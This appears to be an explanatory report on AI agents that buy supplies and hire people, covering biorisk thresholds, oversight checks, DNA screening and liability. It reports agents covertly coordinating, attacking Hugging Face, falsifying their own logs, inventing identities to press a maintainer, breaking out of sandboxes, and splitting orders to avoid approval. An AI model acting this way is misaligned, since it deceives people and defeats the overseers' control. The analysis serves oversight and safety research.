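Dividing work among several people can hide its purpose, because each person sees only a small part. A supplier knows somebody ordered a component, and a worker knows how to assemble one piece, but neither may know what the finished object does. Honest companies divide work in the same way to save money or to keep a new product secret, so an unexplained task is not suspicious in itself. People have always been able to organise work like this, but somebody had to plan it, write the instructions and answer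 questions, and an agent could do much of that.

Dividing the work this way also leaves evidence in many places. Purchases create payment records, deliveries need an address, and every supplier or worker can refuse, ask what the job is for or call the police. If 50 people each had a 2% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The 2% is only an illustration, and people who see less of a project are less likely to suspect anything. Still, hiring help increases the risk of being caught because it creates witnesses that a person working alone would not have.

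The agent's own records may reveal more than anything a supplier sees, since they can contain the whole plan. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. But records do not always reveal intent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated users can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, which is partly why the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

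### Developers' judgements on chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their risk judgements in system cards, which describe how a developer tested a model before release. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. OpenAI rates its models as High or, one level above, Critical. The companies define their levels separately, so a High rating does not mean the same as CB-1.

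| Model | Date in 2026 | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Treated as CB-1; CB-2 not reached, but less clearly than for earlier models |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | CB-1 reached; CB-2 not reached, with some uncertainty |
| GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's biology model | 30 October | High |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | CB-2 not reached |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | High |

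In June, Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that want to do harm. By September, it had placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because the model could not replace the scarce experts. Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to the Mythos models and puts stricter safeguards on the Fable versions that everyone else can use.

The November judgement rests partly on an exercise with teams of experts. According to results quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 was poor at judging which technical details mattered. thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but objects that Anthropic has not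 explained what result would have crossed the threshold.

Another outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, which covers Mythos 5.1, notes that the evidence depends on studies requiring a lot of expert labour. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knows of dates from May. Slow studies may not keep up when a new model comes out every month or two. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes extra levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. Such a scale would rate an agent that could organise labour and supplies as a greater risk even if it had no new knowledge of weapons.

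The biosecurity organisation SecureBio independently tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in the model's biological abilities compared with earlier models, but no distinct jump. SecureBio was more concerned that an early version rarely refused requests for help evading screening when OpenAI's external filters were switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all such requests. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout.

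None of these judgements covers an agent that buys supplies, hires people and learns from what they build. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that its tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine a model's capacity to cause biological harm. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a recent test that comes closer to practical work, in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a laboratory procedure GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. The test used harmless organisms and a simulated laboratory, so the model did not have to deal with suppliers who might refuse an order or workers who might make mistakes.

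The strongest reason for doubt is that a plan is much easier to obtain than a working weapon. In the laboratory trial with 153 beginners, access to language models produced no significant benefit. But researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. Better models might make fewer mistakes, so the trial's result may not last.

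The loop would help a well-resourced group mostly through the model's expertise, since the group already has suppliers and staff. A lone beginner has neither and would have to trust strangers, without being able to tell whether the agent's instructions or the strangers' work were any good. In Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Sella Nevo of RAND says that nobody knows exactly how fast AI's abilities in biology will advance or who will try to exploit them first. There is no public case of anyone using a closed hardware loop to make a weapon.

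### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can also cause harm that its user never wanted. The danger is greatest when the agent can reach its goal only by means it isn't permitted to use, and nobody is watching closely enough to step in. These conditions held in two cybersecurity tests of agents in July 2026.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The research organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software. They sent more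 than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments, and others in turn delegated parts of their work.

About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They also worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions, because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check those records. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

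METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of the models. They delegated much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. The attack is not in dispute, but these limits make the exact counts less certain.

The second case took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

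In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm but concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

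Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have been Mythos 5's. That is 21% of its 43 runs, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model misbehaves. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI had also allowed internet access, switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents no explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means.

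AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model recognised that its actions affected real people. The public account of the incident also comes mostly from AISI. The institute plans to have METR review the incident independently, and it declined an interview with Scientific American.

### What carries over to buying and hiring

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot. A reader replied with a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found secrecy and communication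 useful. Either explanation has much the same consequence for someone who gives an agent a budget, because even under the simpler one, a difficult task and a persistent agent are enough to produce this behavior.

Hardware projects often involve tasks that the agent cannot complete as stated. A user might ask for the temperature logger by Friday for $40, when the only suitable sensor costs $30 and takes two weeks to arrive. A well-behaved agent would report that the request is impossible. An agent that behaved like those in the July tests might spend money without permission or mislead a supplier about who the customer is.

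| Behaviour in the July tests | What it could look like in a hardware project | Evidence from buying, hiring or building |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing identities to press a maintainer | Deceiving a supplier, or pressing a worker to skip a safety check | GPT-4 lied to a TaskRabbit worker in 2023, with no money or safety at stake for the worker |
| Falsifying records | Reporting a test that nobody ran | Two small models did this on a radio bench |
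| Coordinating through an unapproved channel | Several purchasing agents pursuing a plan that no user approved | Simulated shops coordinated their prices |
| Passing on tasks outside the original job | Hiring people for work that the user never requested | No test known |

In the July tests, agents had no money, suppliers or paid workers. Nobody has systematically tested whether a current agent will deceive people it hires to get a physical job done, or how often those people would refuse. The shop experiments mostly tested whether people could fool the agent. RoboBuilder and JARVIS, the two hardware projects that came closest to a closed loop, set tasks in which a dishonest purchase would not have helped.

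People may be easier to mislead in hired work than in software. The maintainer's job was to review proposed changes, and the code was there to read. Someone hired to solder a board isn't employed to review the project, and the client decides whether they get paid. Physical work does allow some time to intervene, because an agent that orders a part has to wait for somebody to pack and deliver it, and somebody can cancel the order before then. The agents at OpenAI, by contrast, went from their first messages to a large attack in about three days. But once a worker has energised a circuit or mixed two substances, nobody can undo it by restoring a backup.

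The main objection to generalizing from these results is that the conditions were unusual and the models are already out of date. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a later Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the agent. Most scenarios could be solved only by breaking out, so an agent that obeyed the limits would usually fail its task.

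| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a more than twelvefold improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, but 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is still about 56 violations. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was in a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. If a model keeps to the limits partly because the situation looks like a test, it might behave differently when placing a real order with a supplier.

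### AI-directed labour and who holds power

Agents that work as intended could also cause serious harm if they give a few people control over a very large amount of labour. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls the process that could lead to this an industrial explosion. *The industrial explosion*, by Hadshar and Davidson, starts by assuming that AI systems can do nearly all the mental work in an economy, including research, engineering and management. Expertise is then cheap, but there are still too few robots to do the physical work.

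The argument then has three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. An inexperienced person with a phone and a camera could receive expert instructions for each step of a job, and AI engineers could improve the machines and methods that workers use. Hadshar and Davidson think this could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and automated factories build more robots and factories, perhaps doubling in number about once a year. In the third, machines that build things atom by atom could multiply much faster. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources would set.

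Agents would use human labour first because many people are already available, while somebody would have to build the robots. Robots could then replace people quickly if they are cheap. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* describes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of one worker who costs $30 an hour. It would save 30 × 24 × 7 = $5,040 a week and pay for itself in about six weeks. This estimate ignores electricity and repairs and assumes the robot does as much per hour as a person. At a quarter of a person's speed, the robot would pay for itself in about 24 weeks, which most companies would still consider an excellent investment.

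Fast growth of this kind could change the balance of power between countries. Suppose one country produces a quarter of the world's output and doubles it every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. After two years, its output has gone from 1 to 4 and everyone else's from 3 to 3.18, so it produces more than all the others combined. It could then build more weapons than they could, or buy what it needed from them. Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage and win the industrial race even after losing the race to develop the most advanced AI. One plausible reason is that such a government can assign land and workers to new factories with less resistance.

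Some readers have argued that Forethought's estimates are too low. David Manheim argued that the section on AI-directed labour relies too heavily on a normal distribution of worker quality, in which the best workers are only moderately better than average. Suppose an average worker makes 10 parts a day, with a standard deviation of 2. The best worker in a thousand then makes about 16, so instructions that raised everyone to that level would increase output by about 60%. If the distribution had a fat tail, the best worker might make 100, and instructions that raised everyone to that level would increase output tenfold. Another reader objected to treating the growth of living things as an upper limit for machines, because evolution may not have found the fastest way to reproduce.

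A more basic objection is that poor instructions may not be the main limit on most workers' output. If a worker loses 30% of the day to mistakes and bad planning, perfect direction raises output by at most 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times. The rest of the day goes on lifting, driving, waiting for glue to dry and other work that better advice does not remove. A tenfold increase would therefore also need better machines and methods, which depend on factories, materials and deliveries that already have long queues. Hadshar and Davidson can answer that AI engineers would redesign the slow steps too. The speed of that work would depend on how many physical trials each redesign takes. RoboBuilder's agents needed real failures to correct a simulator of toy bricks.

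The first stage also leaves power with the people who do the work. If an AI system directs a million workers to do something they consider wrong, they can quit, strike or tell a journalist, and a ruler or company that depends on them cannot ignore them. But workers who each receive a small task through an app may not know what the work is for or who else is doing it, which makes collective refusal harder to organise. Robots would remove the need for workers' consent, so the move from human labour to robots matters more for the concentration of power than the speed of growth alone.

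Nothing in the record of 2026 resembles the start of such an explosion. RentAHuman has hundreds of thousands of registered workers but far fewer tasks, and people appear to set most of those. The San Francisco shop that an agent managed was losing money. These examples are weak evidence about systems that could do all mental work, since current agents cannot. They are still relevant to the first stage, which requires AI managers better than human ones. Nobody is known to have run a direct test, which would give human and AI managers similar workshops, workers and budgets and compare their output over a year.

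## Approval, screening and records as means of oversight

The user, several suppliers, perhaps a hired worker and the control software of a few machines can all stop an agent's design before it becomes a working device. The most common check on agents today is the approval gate, where the agent cannot continue until a named person agrees. Gates work badly if that person gets too little information or too many requests. Other checks, such as a supplier's refusal to ship or a printer's temperature limit, do not depend on the user.

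### Where each check fits

The table applies seven checks to the greenhouse project, including the heater switch that its owner might add later. The times are rough estimates.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the design | A function the owner never wanted, or a missing safety cut-out | Faults that do not show in a drawing | An hour or more for a competent reviewer |
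| Spending limits | Orders above a total or from an unlisted seller | A cheap part that is wrong or dangerous | Under a second in software |
| Screening by the supplier | Listed goods and suspicious customers | Ordinary parts with a harmful purpose | Seconds, or days if staff have to investigate |
| Information for the worker | Instructions that the worker recognises as unsafe | Hazards that the worker does not understand or the agent leaves out | A few minutes of reading |
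| Limits on machines | Too much heat, speed or power | A dangerous object made within the limits | Almost none |
| Independent measurement | False or mistaken test reports | Faults outside the test plan | Ten minutes for the logger's current, days at an outside laboratory |
| Record of the whole project | Steps that are harmful only in combination | Anything done outside the recorded tools | Almost none to write, hours to read |

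The main drawback of an approval gate is usually the wait for an answer. If the logger project has three gates and each answer takes four hours, they add 12 hours to a 13-day cycle, or about 4%. On a bench like JARVIS's, which built and tested a board in 2 hours 39 minutes, one four-hour wait would be longer than the whole run. Careful approval therefore adds relatively little time as long as deliveries are slow, but people with automated benches have a reason to use it less often.

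### A laboratory agent that gets permission once

An agent can ask for approval less often if people approve a set of limits instead of each action. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 20 November 2026) describes an agent at the University of Toronto that works within such limits. It had to find the best of several ways to make an organic dye. People prepared 28 small samples by hand, and the agent chose one to measure, interpreted the results and chose the next. The instrument it used separates a sample's ingredients and identifies them by mass.

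The agent first drafts the limits for a series of measurements, which Liu and colleagues call a campaign. The limits cover the goal, the measuring method, the allowed samples, the amount to inject and the maximum number of injections. A researcher reviews and approves them once, and separately turns on a switch that allows the agent to act.

| Without permission | After a person's permission | Never |
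|---|---|---|
| Read the project's records | Measure the approved samples | Approve its own campaign |
| Search the literature and analyse data | Repeat failed measurements | Exceed the number of injections |
| Prepare forms for a person to submit | Submit a single measurement outside a campaign | Measure an unregistered sample |
| Write notes and results | Register a new plate of samples | Delete records or change its own log |

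The agent has no direct connection to the instrument. Each request first goes through software on the laboratory server, which checks the switch, the emergency stop and the approved limits. The database service then confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the right project. Finally, a program on the instrument's own computer checks that the method is on an approved list and that nobody else is using the instrument. If a check fails, the agent receives an error message with the reason.

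During the physical campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them. In one case, the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had turned on the switch. After the refusal, it posted the request for the researcher to review. The other 11 involved practical problems, such as repeated requests, samples already in the queue or an instrument in use. The agent once worked for 8 hours 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results.

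These refusals are good evidence that the checks ran, but weak evidence that the checks would stop an agent determined to bypass them, because this agent could do its task within the limits.

The test also showed that an approved limit could be changed outside the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every sample measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign record. The campaign used only 20 injections, but any program with the same access to the record could change a limit in the same way. The limit also did not count 11 single measurements that the agent had submitted before the campaign was approved.

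Nobody tested the emergency stop during the campaign. It blocks new requests but lets a measurement in progress finish, which is acceptable for this instrument but might not be for a heater. The checks also do not assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous. Liu and colleagues suggest having a separate chemical-safety agent do this before a person approves the limits.

A limit can also change how an agent works. Liu and colleagues replayed the stored data to the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, under different limits on the number of injections. Under tight limits, it typically reached the best sample at about its seventh injection, while a random order would take 14.5 on average. When allowed all 28 injections, it went through the plate in order and reached the best sample only on its 21st. That was a single run, but it suggests that a generous limit can make an agent less selective.

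### Harmless steps that add up

An owner who approves requests one at a time can miss the purpose of a project, because each request shows only part of it. Suppose the greenhouse owner tells the agent not to build anything that connects to the mains. Over two weeks the agent asks to buy a relay (a switch that an electrical signal operates), a mains plug and a plastic case, and then to change the firmware. The parts are cheap and each request is ordinary, so an owner who reads them days apart could approve all four, even though together they make a heater switch that connects to the mains.

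An agent can avoid an approval rule by splitting a purchase into smaller orders. If only orders above $25 need approval, it can place five orders of $20 and spend $100 without asking. In tests described in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a payment always worked when there was no limit on the total and never worked when there was one.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information helps people notice when permitted actions combine into something forbidden. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests in email, document and purchasing tasks. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies full invoice records into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal,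 so a volunteer can detect the problem only from the file's history.

Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The volunteers were divided into four groups, each with a different approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
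| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the exact action, and then the instructions and the log as well. The combined statement may have helped further, but with 20 people per group, the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the statement did not help, and both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. Better screens also led people to refuse legitimate requests slightly more often.

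For the greenhouse, the combined statement might read: "With the relay and plug already ordered, this firmware will switch mains power." It would appear next to the owner's original instruction. An owner who saw both would not need to remember what the agent had bought two weeks earlier.

### Why people approve without reading

Frequent requests make human approval less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after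 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in these results, which it published to explain why an automatic reviewer would replace most of the requests. The reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than an owner would, because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the decline within sessions fits the idea that people stop reading after many similar requests.

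People do better in shorter sessions with clearer descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Those who had to approve every action took 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action. Even in this short session, they blocked only 59.6% of the seven overreaching actions.

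Standing rules did not solve this. Another group in Yan's study set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. When the assistant asked about an action beyond its task, they approved it 67% of the time. Overall they blocked only about 40% of such actions, yet they felt no less in control than the others. Yan recruited some of this group later than the rest, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

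Frequent approval can also mislead a company about how much its staff trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) finds that repeated approvals by software practitioners may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A company that raises an agent's spending limit because staff have never refused a purchase may be relying on approvals that staff gave without thinking.

Some users switch approval off. Of 290 reports about agents and users' files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking. Another 31 involved approval requests that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) finds that commercial agents often leave users to choose between answering many requests and relying on an automatic reviewer they can barely control.

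Asking people to approve whole plans instead of single steps seems more promising. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. Plans may need changes more often, but users evidently read many of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approving whole plans as one way to reduce fatigue. Another is to let an agent act freely inside a sandbox, which Anthropic reports cut requests by 84%.

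Design files and simulations can serve as the sandbox for hardware. The agent can redraw the logger's board repeatedly without asking, because the work stays on the computer. The owner could then approve the complete design and its total cost before the first order, and approve again before anyone connects a device to the mains. A change in the device's function, hazards or total cost should require a new approval, but substituting a resistor with the same ratings should not.

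### How suppliers screen orders for DNA

A supplier can catch a dangerous order even if the user wants the agent to place it. Companies that make DNA to order have the most developed screening. A customer sends the sequence as text, and the company makes and ships the molecule. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a company that screens orders compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks whether the customer looks suspicious, then decides whether to fill, delay or reject the order.

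Screening works better for DNA than for most goods because the order itself describes the product. It applies equally to a person and to an agent ordering on someone's behalf. Many major companies screen voluntarily, but not all companies do. About 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count, so rules in one country cannot cover the whole market.

Screening that compares orders with known threats can miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble any of them. An order can also look harmless on its own, as the agents' requests did. Partly for this reason, GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls for suppliers to keep records of orders. Investigators could then trace a threat to its source even if no single sequence had raised concern.

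It is also hard to know how well companies screen. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argues that letting suppliers vouch for their own compliance left dangerous gaps, and it asks for third-party tests. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, has set goals for 2030 that include such tests. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic trials, while legitimate customers can still buy DNA cheaply and easily (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026).

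### Screening rules in the US, UK and EU

Screening of DNA orders in the US began with voluntary software in the mid-2000s, followed by voluntary government guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. A 2024 White House framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, required anyone with federal funding for life-science research to buy from suppliers that screen. The requirement also covered benchtop machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework.

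Accounts of what followed differ. ChinaTalk says the administration scrapped the framework, but Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, describes a federal standard that was due to change on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would then have to catch sequences whose function makes them dangerous, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. The promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared by 2 October. The supplier Eurofins Genomics also told customers to expect stricter requirements from October, in *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*.

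NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a new policy for federally funded science and calls on Congress to cover everyone else. The policy therefore does not yet cover privately funded customers. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would require screening regulations within a year of becoming law, according to a summary on CongressDocket.

The UK government issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but these bind suppliers only once the European Parliament and the member states adopt them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to American customers.

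### Machine shops, circuit boards and hired work

Most of what a hardware agent orders is much harder to screen than DNA. A factory can tell from the design files whether it can make a circuit board, but not whether the board will control a greenhouse fan or something dangerous. A metal bracket gives even less indication of its use, and there is no database of harmful brackets to check it against. A list of common components with possible harmful uses would include much of a distributor's catalogue.

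Screening for rare threats also produces many false alarms. If a group of board factories received a million orders a year, ten of them for something dangerous, a filter that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless orders would raise about 10,000 false alarms. At 15 minutes per review, checking the flagged orders would take staff about 2,500 hours a year. Fewer than one review in a thousand would find a real threat, so staff could easily develop the same habit of approval as Claude Code's users.

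Three parts of DNA screening could still apply to hardware orders. Suppliers could check orders against short lists of goods that are already restricted, such as those under export controls. They could also verify which person or company is behind an agent's account, and keep order records for investigators. Together these measures would make it harder to use an agent anonymously, and none of them requires a factory to guess what an ordinary circuit board is for.

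A labour marketplace can more easily notice a pattern, because it holds the messages and every task from an account. It could compare the tasks and ask the client about an unexplained combination. On RentAHuman, though, an agent can open an account with just a name and an email address, and a client who wanted to hide a project could spread it over several accounts or websites. Checking the identity of the person who pays would make this harder, but would also add a step for someone who needs one small board soldered.

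### What workers should be told

A worker can refuse a dangerous task only if they know enough to recognise it. For a physical task directed by an agent, the worker should know before accepting it:

- that an AI agent writes the instructions, and which person or company is responsible for it;
- what the finished device does and what their own part of the work is for;
- any hazards, such as mains voltage, heat or harmful fumes;
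- who will receive their photographs and videos, and for how long;
- how to reach a person, and what they will be paid if they stop for safety reasons.

This takes a few minutes to read, and much of it also helps with quality. For example, someone who knows that a board will switch a heater may ask why it has no fuse.

The agent may lie, as GPT-4 did to a TaskRabbit worker in 2023, so the marketplace should supply the client's identity instead of letting the agent type it in. An honest description also won't protect a worker who doesn't know that a certain wire is dangerous, so the marketplace could accept only qualified electricians for mains work. Nobody is known to have tested whether fuller information leads workers to refuse more unsafe tasks from agents.

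If a client fears that a full explanation would reveal a product before its launch, a short description would usually be enough. A worker needs to know that a board switches a mains heater, but not who will sell the product or how the firmware works. If a client will not disclose even that much, the worker has good reason to decline.

### A record of the whole project

A project record connects the request, each version of the design, every order, the instructions to workers, the machine commands and the test results. It lets a reviewer see that the relay, the plug and the firmware belong to one device. The record is useful as a check only if it comes from the tools that carry out the actions, and not only from the agent's own description. JARVIS's attempt ledger and the locked files of Self-Building Labs cover parts of such a record for a single bench.

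Hossain and colleagues built software that keeps this kind of record for office tasks. It traces which earlier files went into each new one and compares the result of the next action with the user's instructions. When the software could block actions, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52. Legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120, and each check took about 24 milliseconds.

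The software did much worse when part of the activity was missing from its data. It detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. Because it blocked anything it could not assess, the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell to 77%. Hardware projects would leave many such gaps, for example when a worker uses a spare part from a drawer or a factory changes a component after a phone call. Asking a person about these cases would block less legitimate work than refusing them automatically, but it would bring back some of the requests that tire people out.

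The record creates a privacy risk because it could contain an unreleased design, the prices from every supplier and a video of a worker's kitchen. To reduce this risk, the agent's operator could hold the full record and give each supplier only a project number and a short statement of purpose. Investigators could then request the rest after an accident or with a court order. This protects the privacy of legitimate projects, but an operator who means harm could refuse to hand over the record or delete it. Suppliers' own order records would provide a partial copy outside that operator's control.

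The costs would burden small makers most. If identity checks and record-keeping cost a maker $2,000 a year, they would add two cents to the cost of each logger in a yearly output of 100,000, but $400 to each in an output of five. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) counters that uniform rules for DNA orders would help competition, because companies that already screen voluntarily bear a cost that others avoid. That argument is weaker for circuit boards, where hardly any orders pose a comparable danger.

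The checks should depend on how much harm the device could do. For a logger that runs on a coin cell, a spending limit, one approval of the design and an honest measurement of the current it draws are probably enough. A switch for a mains heater also needs review by someone qualified, and whoever builds it needs to know what they are building. If every hobbyist had to meet the requirements for the heater switch, many would avoid the official services and work without any checks.

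## Who is legally answerable

A device can pass all of these checks and still hurt somebody. Suppose a small company that sells greenhouse equipment has an agent produce 20 switches for electric heaters. Each heater draws 2,000 watts at 230 volts, or about 8.7 amperes, but the agent misreads a catalogue and orders relays rated for 5 amperes. The heat in a relay's contacts rises with the square of the current, so these relays produce about three times as much heat as they would at their rated current. A person hired through a website solders the boards, following the agent's instructions. Months later, one switch catches fire and burns a customer.

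Nobody at the company chose the relay. The distributor shipped the part the agent ordered, and the worker soldered it correctly. US contract law and EU product law make it fairly clear who pays for the relays and who compensates the customer, but it is much less clear who had a duty to make the worker's task safe.

### The order for the relays

In the United States, the company would almost certainly have to pay for the relays. The main rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that almost every state has adopted. Under *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version, two parties' software can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what the software did. California's version has the same wording, according to FindLaw. Software can also form a contract with a person, such as the worker who accepts the agent's offer, if that person was free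 to refuse and had reason to know what accepting would do.

Under UETA, such software is an "electronic agent", which also covers much simpler programs, such as those that reorder stock automatically. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI shopping agents can "probably" enter binding transactions for their users. Some caution is sensible because the law is older than language models, but it would be odd if a company could avoid being bound by a bad order just because nobody had read it.

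Section 14 does not settle what happens if the agent makes a gross mistake, such as ordering 20,000 relays instead of 20. Contract law sometimes releases a buyer if the seller knew about the mistake. When software also acts for the seller, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the seller's.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on trades in which programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and expected when writing the program, found no knowledge of a mistake, and upheld the trades. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, reasoning that any reasonable trader would have seen at once that the price was wrong.

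The majority's approach suits programs that follow fixed rules. A language model can order a quantity that neither its developer nor its user had in mind, so what they knew may be of little help to a court. Mance's approach would be easier to apply, since a court could ask whether an honest distributor would have queried the order. No court is known to have decided such a case about a language-model agent. If the company had used a signed spending mandate, it could at least show which limits the distributor was able to check.

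### The worker who solders the switches

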